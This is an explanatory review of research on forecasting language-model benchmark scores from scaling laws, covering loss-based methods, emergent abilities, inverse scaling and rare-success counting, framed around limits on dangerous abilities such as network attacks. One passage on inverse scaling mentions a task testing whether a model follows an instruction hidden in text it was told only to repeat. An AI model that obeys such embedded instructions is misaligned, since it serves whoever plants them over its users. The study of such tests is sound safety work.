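The analysis covered five families of models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, it measured the correlation between training compute and the result of each step. On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step didn't change the models' ranking. The third reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%, and the fourth reduced it further.

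The third step brings in the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It gets the question right if it gives each of the other three 0.2, but wrong if it gives one of them 0.6 and the others zero. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

A larger model usually gives more probability to the correct answer, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that it usually gives more to the wrong ones too. This makes sense, because test writers try to make the wrong answers plausible. For any given probability of the correct answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These variations don't cancel out over a whole test, since moving probability from one wrong answer to another matters only if one of them is nearly as probable as the correct answer.

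Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong answer to every question, though they don't know whether anyone could do this accurately. Bhagia and colleagues tried something simpler, a version of task loss that takes the wrong answers into account. It cut the second stage's average error from 3.6% to 2.75%. But the values of this new loss are so close together that small errors in the first stage become large ones in the second. On PIQA, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the new loss raised the error on MMLU from 0.3 points to 10.4.

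Most of the abilities that worry regulators involve producing an answer rather than choosing one from a list. Working attack code, for example, can be written in countless ways, so the probability a model gives to one particular program is little evidence of whether it could write another that works. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious which loss a two-stage forecast should use for tests that require code or a free-form answer. The direct method counts successes, so it doesn't require choosing a loss, but it needs small models that succeed at least some of the time.

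### Equal loss with different training data

Predicting a test score from loss assumes that two models with the same loss have the same abilities. This is roughly true of models trained on the same data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's loss on one collection of text relates to its loss on others and on test questions. The relationship depended mainly on the pre-training data. It changed little with model size, training settings, the method of splitting text into tokens, or a switch from a Llama-style network to Mamba, which has a very different design.

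Loss is an average, so a predicted loss doesn't show which tasks a model will be able to do. Two models may have the same average loss on a mixed collection of text even though one predicts novels well and computer code badly, and the other does the reverse. Only the second would be much use to someone who wanted to break into a network.

Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same architecture on the same sources of web, code, mathematics and other data, changing only the proportions. At equal compute, the two series had large differences in their scores on HellaSwag and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Ge and colleagues also found that publicly available models from several developers had different scores on MMLU and BBH at the same loss.

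One method gives some tokens more weight than others when calculating the loss, using weights fitted to existing models' scores on a particular test. A developer could use this method for a familiar ability, but not for one that no model has yet shown, because there would be no scores to learn from.

Krajewski and colleagues report an extreme case. They trained their main series of models on 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics, and its scores on code and mathematics tests rose predictably. They trained a second series only on C4, a web text dataset. Its general knowledge scores rose just as smoothly, but its code and mathematics scores stayed near chance.

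Leaving out the relevant data seems to keep an ability low, at least in small models, which can help a developer who wants that result. But because the data affects what the model can do, the developer also has to settle the data before making the forecast and then stick to it. Developers often change the mix towards the end of pre-training. When Meta finished training its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a small amount of mathematical data, including the training questions for two mathematics tests, the model's scores on those tests improved by 24.0% and 6.4%. The improvement for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. The OLMo 2 forecasts cover only the first stage of pre-training, before the mix changes.

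### Why recent studies disagree

Two papers from 2025 seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether scores are predictable. The first, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), reexamined earlier results from Gadre and colleagues, who had tested models on 46 tasks. It found a smooth, predictable relationship between loss and score on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as loss improved, went up and then down, were too noisy to read, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

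Krajewski and colleagues fitted their direct formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested it on models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks. The error was smallest on SciQ, a set of science questions, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points.

The two groups disagree partly because they defined success differently. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted sudden, S-shaped rises as failures because such curves are hard to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues expected an S-shape and used a formula that produces one, so they might have predicted scores on some of the tasks that Lourie and colleagues rejected. That formula can't describe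 a score that falls as compute grows, or one that rises and then falls.

The choice of tasks matters more. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks on which their models did clearly better than guessing, and left out of the fit any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. This is reasonable for a developer who wants to know how quickly an existing ability will improve. The 46 tasks included some from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection, and they acknowledge that scores on such mixtures may look step-like or go up and down. They also say that their method becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task.

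The experimental designs were also very different. Krajewski and colleagues trained all their models themselves with one recipe, and the models in their twelve-benchmark test also shared one data mix and one ratio of tokens to parameters. Lourie and colleagues show how sensitive the trends are to these choices. They compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, the two groups had the same scores at the same loss when the researchers measured the loss on C4. When they measured it on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored far higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a reading-comprehension test, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which group scored higher at the same loss.

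Even on the same task, scores can follow different trends in two projects. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that both Gadre's team and a second team had used, and three showed clearly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down in Gadre's results but rose cleanly in the second team's, perhaps partly because Gadre's version had fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second team's results, but only because those models' losses were too similar for one to show.

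The scoring rule can also change the forecast. On coding tests, a model may get one attempt at each problem or many. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula to HumanEval scores using both training compute and the number of attempts. Its predictions were off by an average of 2.8 points for combinations they had left out of the fit. Extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute. A limit based on single attempts would therefore understate what a user could get from the model by trying many times, and by more as models grow.

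Researchers also disagree about whether to predict the loss first or predict task performance directly. Bhagia and colleagues tried a direct formula, and its average errors were above 30 points. Krajewski and colleagues compared the methods on their own models and found that a direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, while two versions of the two-stage method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the difference to errors in the first stage that grow in the second.

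The difference is probably due to how much data each study had per constant. Bhagia and colleagues estimated seven constants from only 16 finished models, and their formula predicted the same CommonsenseQA score for every model size. Krajewski and colleagues estimated two constants using dozens of compute budgets. The two-stage method gets more data from a small set of models because every version of a model saved during training supplies a point for the second stage. In the Apple comparison, the two-stage curves often fit the existing data better than the direct formula but still gave worse forecasts, so a developer can't choose a method by how well it fits the small models.

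Still, the Apple result is not a strong basis for a limit on a much larger model. Its test covered a 6.7-fold increase in compute, compared with 1,000-fold for GPT-4's HumanEval forecast and 3,800-fold for the first stage of Meta's forecast. When Bhagia and colleagues reduced their ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Krajewski and colleagues also report average errors but no prediction intervals, which a developer would need to estimate how likely a score is to exceed a limit.

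### Averages and single tasks

Forecasts are usually better for an average over many tasks than for any one of them, because a higher-than-expected score on one task can offset a lower-than-expected score on another. Gadre and colleagues found that the average error rate over 17 tasks followed the loss closely. But Lourie and colleagues later analyzed results from the same project and found that only 18 of 46 individual tasks were predictable.

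In a 2024 study, Owen also forecast scores on broad collections of tasks, using an S-shaped curve relating compute to score. According to Ge and colleagues' summary, Owen found that scores on two such collections, BBH and MMLU, were predictable and that the errors shrank as the fit included more models. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to professional law.

An accurate forecast of an average can hide the one result a regulator cares about. If a benchmark has 20 equally weighted tasks and the score on one of them jumps from 10% to 90%, the average rises by only 4 points. A 4-point forecast error would look good by the standards of this field. A developer who wants to claim a limit on hacking therefore needs a forecast for hacking tasks in particular, which is less reliable than a forecast of an average.

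### Forecasts from expert solutions

A newer approach is to look for signs of progress in models that still fail the test. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (May 2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues proposed measuring how well a model can follow an expert's solution. They give the model a worked solution written by a person or a stronger model. At each token, they record how the model's predictions compare with what the expert wrote, for example whether the expert's next token was among the model's five most probable. They average the results, sometimes giving more weight to rare words or to points where the model is uncertain. Combining ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting them gives 80 proxy metrics.

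A model that can't solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial step once it has seen the steps before it. A proxy that measures this probability can therefore improve while the test score stays at zero or at the level of guessing. Ordinary loss also improves smoothly, but it weights every word of general text equally, and most of those words have nothing to do with the task.

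Patel and colleagues first used the proxies to rank 18 models from six families on hard reasoning tests. They chose how to combine the metrics on some of the tests and checked the ranking on others. The proxy ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the models' true ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. The poor result for loss would be expected from the work of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, since these models had learned from different data.

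They then used versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during the first 80,000 steps of pre-training to predict its scores on ten tests after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error was 2.4 points for the proxies, 5.9 for loss and 5.5 for Owen's compute-based curve fitting. On HellaSwag, the proxy missed by 0.3 points and the other two methods by about 10.

The proxies gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA, the proxy missed by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exact. No single metric worked best on every test, so for each one Patel and colleagues chose the metric with the most regular trend early in training. All ten tests were multiple-choice, like those in the OLMo 2 table. For the harder reasoning tests, they extrapolated the proxies but did not forecast the scores.

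To forecast a dangerous ability this way, someone would need to supply expert solutions, and a model might succeed in a way no expert had written down. Patel and colleagues have not tried the method on tasks that take many steps with tools, as an attack on a network would. Their forecasts also start from the early part of the same training run. A forecast made before training would have to extrapolate the proxy from small models to a much larger one, and they leave open whether its regular trend holds across model sizes.

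## Why do some abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

On some tests, small models score at the level of guessing while compute grows by several orders of magnitude, and then larger models do much better. A formula fitted to the small models' scores would miss the jump because those scores show no upward trend. Researchers disagree about how many of these jumps are real changes in the models and how many come from the way the tests are scored. If the scoring causes a jump, a developer might still forecast it from a smoother measure of the same ability.

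### Abilities found only in larger models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, introduced the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models don't have and larger models do. They collected dozens of examples from published results. In one, GPT-3's arithmetic performance began to jump at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA models didn't make the same jump until about 10^23 FLOP, five times as much.

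Another example is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and neither did Chinchilla, which was trained with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers thought the cause might be the model's design or its training task, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But PaLM, a model of the same general kind as GPT-3 that Google trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, scored well above chance. A developer who had concluded from GPT-3's failure that such models could not do the task would have been wrong.

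Ways of getting more out of a model can be emergent too. In Google's experiments, asking models to write out their reasoning before answering beat ordinary prompting only from about 10^23 FLOP. Instruction tuning made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks and helped only at around 100 billion. A developer who tries a technique on small models may conclude that it adds nothing. (Wei and colleagues add that these thresholds aren't fixed, and that better training data may produce an ability with less compute.)

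### How the scoring rule can produce a jump

The best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argues that models often improve smoothly and that the scoring rule makes the improvement look abrupt.

Suppose an answer needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10.

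| Success per step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising the chance of getting each step right from 0.5 to 0.8 adds only 11 percentage points to the score for whole answers. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds another 49. The average number of wrong steps, a measure that gives partial credit, falls smoothly.

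Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that succeeds at 60% of steps gets about 0.6% of whole answers right, so on a test of 100 questions it will more often than not score zero and appear unable to do the task.

A model with a loss of *L* on each token gives the correct token a probability of e^(−L), so it gets a ten-token answer right with a probability of about e^(−10L). If the loss falls smoothly as the model grows, as the loss laws predict, the score for long answers rises steeply.

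Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped suddenly with model size when they scored answers by exact match, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest models got some of them exactly right.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, the source of many of the reported jumps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which both give full marks or none. The researchers also created a jump on purpose by changing the scoring. Image-recognition networks that improved gradually at classifying single images seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying a whole set correctly.

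### When the outcome is all or nothing

Smooth improvement on individual steps explains many of the sudden jumps in measured ability, but it does little to support a claimed limit. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a network hasn't broken in. Exact-match scoring is a harsh way to measure a model's progress at arithmetic, but for an attack like this it measures the outcome people care about. If the attack's success rate rises from 11% to 60%, the danger has grown by that much, even if the model improved smoothly at each step.

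Based on this reply, a developer could try to forecast the jump by measuring success at each step in small models, extending that smoother trend, and calculating the chance of completing all ten steps. Small errors in the per-step forecast would become larger errors in the result. If the forecast is 0.90 per step and the finished model reaches 0.95, the predicted success rate for the whole task is 35% and the real one is 60%.

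The calculation also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Suppose a model gets 90% of steps right on a set of ten-step problems. If every answer contains exactly one mistake, the model gets no whole answer right. If all its mistakes fall in one answer out of ten, it gets 90% of answers right.

A model may also be able to notice a failed step and try again. If it gets one retry per step, and the retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, success per step rises from 0.80 to 0.96, and success on the whole task rises from 11% to 66%. The developer also has to know the steps, which is difficult for an attack that nobody has carried out yet.

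Wei and colleagues had already looked at smoother measures in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved even while the scores of small models stayed flat. But they couldn't use the loss to predict where the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that many jumps occur on multiple-choice tests, where the lack of partial credit for intermediate steps can explain the jumps only partly, if at all.

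Schaeffer and colleagues write that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that their paper does not rule out real ones.

### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for sudden jumps in ability that remain under smoother scoring. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text, then compared each model's loss with its scores on twelve tests.

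On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the mathematics test GSM8K, and a Chinese counterpart to each), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to climb. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all followed the same curves, so scores depended on the loss a model had reached, whether through size or longer training.

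Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, with two measures that give partial credit. The first, the probability the model gave to the correct option, also stayed flat until the loss fell to the threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but got no better than 0.75.

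A model gets that score of 0.75 by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model that gives one random option a probability of 100% averages 1.5. It could halve its Brier score by learning to spread its probability evenly, without learning any of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice scores disappeared when performance was measured with the Brier score, and Du's result makes that evidence less convincing.

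The threshold for MMLU may be partly due to its format, since small models can only guess when they have to pick a lettered option. Du and colleagues think difficulty is the more likely cause, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the beginning. They didn't try smoother measures on the mathematics tests.

A developer whose models all had a loss above 2.2 could not have told from their MMLU scores that a rise was close. Another developer couldn't simply watch for a loss of 2.2, because the value depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens. Du and colleagues add that larger models won't necessarily bring new thresholds.

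### Differences between runs of the same size

Most scaling studies train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values and the order in which it sees its training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, each with a different random seed. At many sizes, some models did well, others did badly, and few fell in between. The share that did well rose gradually with model size. But the most common result jumped from low to high at the size where the models that did well began to outnumber those that did badly.

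A study with one run per size gets one result at each size, from either the low group or the high group. The curve shows a jump if the result comes from the low group at one size and the high group at the next, and it looks smooth if successive results come from the same group. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found random seeds that produced each kind of curve with the same data and training settings.

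The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a smooth measure based on the model's worst token in each answer. This counts against the view that scoring explains every jump. The results also count against the idea that an ability arrives at one particular size. Models with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, but some runs succeeded with as few as three layers, well below the depth at which most did.

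Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of public language models. They reset the last part of the network to random values and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because its models didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25% or better. The training losses formed only one group, so an accurate loss forecast wouldn't have revealed the split.

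A forecast built on one run per size can therefore miss an ability that some small models would gain. Suppose a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, and each has a 10% chance of gaining the ability. There is a 59% chance that none of them will, and the results will then be a flat line at zero. The planned model might still be more likely than not to gain it. With 20 runs at one of those sizes, the developer would have an 88% chance of seeing the ability at least once. Repeating runs is affordable for small models, and a developer who claims a limit on the planned model's abilities has good reason to do it.

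The planned model will also come from a single run, so the average across runs may predict its score poorly. If half of all runs would score 0% and half 80%, the average forecast is 40%, a score that no run would get. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting both the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. For an upper limit, the developer should use the score of a successful run, unless the chance of success is smaller than the risk the claim allows. An error margin based on a bell curve would be misleading because it assumes that results cluster around one value. How much these differences between runs matter for the largest models is unknown.

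### Small jumps inside a smooth loss curve

Loss can fall smoothly even if a model gains abilities abruptly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that a network learns many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that each quantum is either learned or not. Under this hypothesis, models learn the most useful quanta first, and larger models learn more of them.

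The model assumes that some quanta are needed far more often than others. If they are ranked by how often they help to predict a piece of text, the share of predictions that need number *k* is proportional to:

k^−(α+1)

The constant *α* sets how quickly the quanta become rarer. Each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. After a model has learned the first *n*, the average loss is therefore roughly:

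L = a + c / n^α

Here *a* is the loss that remains after the model has learned everything, and *c* is a constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size, and the loss follows a power law in that size. The curve looks smooth because each quantum contributes little to the total.

Michaud and colleagues checked this with an artificial problem made up of 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. In each subtask, a network had to work out whether three particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd or even number of 1s. The average loss followed a power law as the networks and datasets grew. But each subtask had a rough threshold size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded.

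Real language models gave a less clear result. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at a certain model size. For most, it fell at several sizes. In the theory, this happens because those predictions draw on many quanta. The researchers acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume that learning is smooth at every level. They had only one run per size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the scaling exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

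If the theory is even roughly right, accurate loss forecasts can't rule out a new skill. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for Pythia, which means the thousandth most common quantum would matter for about one prediction in 22,000. Even if learning it lowered the loss on those predictions by 5, the average loss would fall by only about 0.0002. The Delphi forecast was accurate to 0.2%, an error of about 0.004 on a loss of 2, which is nearly 20 times that drop.

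The theory also describes jumps that don't depend on the scoring rule. If a task needs one quantum, the ability appears when the model learns that quantum. If it needs several, the ability appears almost as abruptly when they are close together on the list, and the score rises gradually when they are spread out. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. They don't offer a way to make that estimate, which would be hard for a skill that no model has yet learned.

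### Curves with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, don't try to explain why jumps happen. They offer a formula flexible enough to describe them, made of several power laws joined together. With one break, it is:

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here *y* is the measure of performance, such as the error rate, and *x* is whatever is growing, such as compute or the amount of data. *a* is the limit that *y* approaches, and *b* sets the height of the curve. The break is at *x* = *d*. Well before the break, the last bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with slope *c₀*. The slope becomes *c₀* + *c₁* well after it. A smaller *f* makes the break sharper. Each additional break adds another bracket, and the slope can change sign, so the formula can describe scores that get worse before they get better.

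Caballero and colleagues compared their formula, the broken neural scaling law, with four simpler ones on a public set of scaling results. It extrapolated best on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. But in most of their examples, the points used for fitting already included the region around a break.

For a sharp break, with *f* = 0.05 and *c₁* = 2, the curve's height above its limit *a* differs from an unbroken power law by about one part in ten million when *x* is half of *d*. No real experiment could detect the break from models at that scale, because ordinary variation between runs is far larger. At 90% of *d* the difference is only 1%, but at twice *d* the height is a quarter of the old trend's value. With a gentle break, where *f* = 1, the curve at half of *d* would be 56% below the old trend.

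Caballero and colleagues had this problem with small networks that learned to add four-digit numbers. The break came at about 415 training examples. Even after averaging more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size, they could extrapolate the curve accurately only when their results extended to at least 720 examples, well past the break. When they removed all the noise by generating points from the fitted formula, they still needed points up to 415.

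They conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. A developer who claims a limit on a model's capabilities therefore needs some other reason to think that no such break occurs before the planned model's scale, perhaps from signs of progress that appear before the score changes.

### Scores that fall and then rise

Some scores get worse as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks where this happens. The contest drew 99 entries, and 11 won prizes. The organisers tested the entries on several families of models trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, including some that the entrants couldn't see. Most of the winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, and larger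 models were more likely to correct the mistake.

Another winner, called hindsight neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking. The right answer depends on the odds and the stakes, not the outcome. The prompt begins with worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. In the final question, a bad bet wins or a good bet loses. For instance, someone might risk $100 for a 5% chance of winning $200, and win. The bet was bad, but a model that has picked up the pattern "won, so yes" answers that it was worth taking. Larger models made this kind of mistake more often.

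Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As the models grew, scores on six of the tasks, including hindsight neglect, fell and then rose. Four kept falling, and one rose throughout. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives hindsight neglect as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict, because smaller models had done worse with size and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

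Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that scores can fall and then rise as models grow because each task contains an easier, misleading task, such as judging a bet by its result. In their explanation, small models can do neither task and guess. Medium-sized models learn the misleading task, so their scores drop. Large models can ignore it and do the real one. Zhao and colleagues found another possible reason for a drop. In their counting task, the average score fell over some range of sizes because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

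On hindsight neglect, extending the falling trend would have underestimated the larger model, which is the dangerous error for a bound claim. A falling score would look like unusually good evidence for such a claim because the trend puts the larger model even further below the threshold. A reversal isn't always a large gain, though, and on several of the PaLM tasks the largest model only got back to about the level of the smallest.

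Performance can also improve up to a certain scale and then get worse. This happened on one of the prize tasks, which tests whether a model follows an instruction hidden in text that it has been told only to repeat.

Inverse scaling also occurs in newer models and on standard benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, across the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. These problems made up between 3.9% (the science and mathematics questions in MMLU) and 11.3% (BoolQ) of each benchmark's questions. On them, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, while those with 70 billion or more scored 41% to 54%. These scores exaggerate the gap because the problems were chosen for larger models' failures on them.

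The direction of a trend can also depend on the prompt. On four tasks, PaLM had kept getting worse as it grew. When Wei, Kim and colleagues added one worked example to the prompts, the trend became U-shaped on three of these tasks and flat on the fourth.

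## Can a sudden gain be foreseen from models that do not yet have the ability?

Failing scores alone give a forecaster very little to extrapolate. Researchers have therefore looked for something else in failing models that changes before the score does, as Patel and colleagues did with expert solutions. They have had some success, mostly when the gain required only a small increase in compute. In the best-documented case, researchers used models that could only guess at a task to predict where the gain would begin, which was at about four times those models' compute.

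### Counting very rare successes

A score of zero may only mean that successes are too rare for an ordinary test to detect. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured these rare successes with a method called PassUntil, in which a model attempts the same question until it succeeds once or twice. Two successes in 40,000 attempts, for example, give a success rate of 0.005%. They stopped after about 100,000 attempts if the model had not succeeded.

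They then fitted this formula to the success rates of small models:

P = e^(−c/N^α)

*P* is the success rate, *N* is the number of parameters, and *c* and *α* are constants for the task. The formula has the same shape as Krajewski's direct formula, with model size in place of compute. Suppose −ln *P* halves at each step up in size, and the smallest model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. The next four models would succeed 0.3%, 6%, 24% and 49% of the time. Someone who tested each model once on each of 50 questions would probably see two scores of zero and then a sudden rise.

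Hu's team trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and the other on code mixed with general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the largest model's success rate, both by fitting one curve to the whole test and by fitting a separate curve to each question. For questions that the small models hardly ever solved, they used the loss on the correct answer instead.

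| Test | Training text | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval | Mixed | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | Mixed | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | Mixed | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's best-known result is the forecast in the first row, which missed the actual rate by only 0.05% of that rate. The same method missed by 3%, 2% and 19% in the other rows, so the first result was probably partly luck. The forecasts also covered only a short distance. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and, because the amount of data grew with model size, about 2.6 times the compute. It still failed at least 94% of the time on every test. The experiment shows that researchers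 can forecast small increases in low success rates, but it did not follow any of these tasks to the point where models became competent.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried a similar approach over a much wider range. They gave Pythia models up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 school mathematics problems, then forecast the largest model's results from those of smaller ones. With 1 or 100 attempts per problem, forecasts from compute were reliable only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models with about a thirtieth. Even when the fit included large enough models, the typical error in −ln *P*, where *P* is the success rate, was about 10% for 1 or 100 attempts. With an error of that size, the forecast for a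 true success rate of 5% would be 3.7% or 6.7%.

They also tried predicting success with a formula based on the probability that a model gives to a written reference solution. The formula's constants barely changed when they fitted it to models with 100,000 times less compute than the target, which suggests that the relationship holds over a wide range of compute. But its forecasts were no more accurate overall. To use the formula, a developer would also first have to forecast the probability that the large model will give to the reference solutions.

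Counting rare successes can miss a gain if progress speeds up. Hu and colleagues examined eight BIG-Bench tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster and faster relative to the formula as models grew, so extending the early trend would have underestimated the larger models' performance. They call this "accelerated emergence" and did not predict it. Afterwards, they could describe it with a formula in which two mechanisms inside the network compete to solve the task, but they say they have not confirmed this explanation.

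On the other three tasks, some of the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts. This means, with 95% confidence, that such a model's success rate on a question is below about 0.003%. That limit is tight, but without a single success we cannot tell how quickly the rate is rising. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses far outnumber the rare answers that a model gets right through ability.

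### Training small models on the task

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, give the small models some help. They found that fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples of a task, makes the jump in scores happen in weaker models. The more examples they used, the weaker the models that could beat guessing. Their forecast works backwards from this:

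1. Take versions of a small model saved at different points in pre-training, and note the loss of each.
2. Fine-tune each version on several different amounts of task data, and measure the scores.
3. For each amount of data, find the loss at which scores begin to climb.
4. Fit a curve to the way this loss changes with the amount of data, and extend it to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

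The curve in the last step is:

E = k · (ln D)^α + C

*E* is the loss at which scores begin to climb, *D* is the number of examples, and *k*, *α* and *C* are constants. Without fine-tuning, a model should do better than guessing if its loss is below the value of *E* for an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public family of models. On four tests, the versions with 3 billion parameters did little or no better than guessing, while those with 7 and 13 billion improved before the end of training. Using only the smaller models, they predicted the loss at which improvement starts to within 0.1 on all four tests.

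Snell's team then removed the strongest of the small models from the fit to see how early they could have made the forecast. For MMLU, the forecast still worked when the first model to show the ability had 4.3 times the compute of the strongest model in the fit. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from weaker models failed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast between two successful ones also failed narrowly, which the team attributed to noise.

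Even a successful forecast leaves a fairly wide range of model sizes. The team also used Meta's Llama 2 models to forecast performance on APPS, a difficult programming test on which the largest of them, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of problems. They predicted that scores would begin to climb at a loss about 0.15 lower, which they converted to a model size of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because Meta did not train a larger model on the same data. The team counted an error of 0.1 in loss as a success, but by the same conversion, an error that large could change the predicted model size by a factor of two or more.

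The forecast also depends on the training data. OpenLLaMA's second version was trained on different text, and its MMLU scores began to climb earlier. The method predicted this correctly from the small models of each version.

Snell's team don't know why fine-tuning shifts the jump, or whether the shift would follow the same pattern in models with a very different design. They warn that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, as agents' tasks often do. Small models might fail to attack a computer network even after fine-tuning, and then there would be no shift to measure. Fine-tuning would also require someone to assemble training examples of the dangerous task.

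The forecast is for the point at which a model can do the task from a prompt alone, but fine-tuning gives weaker models the ability. A developer who has promised that nobody could train the model past the threshold would therefore need to use the point at which fine-tuning is enough.

### Comparing many published models

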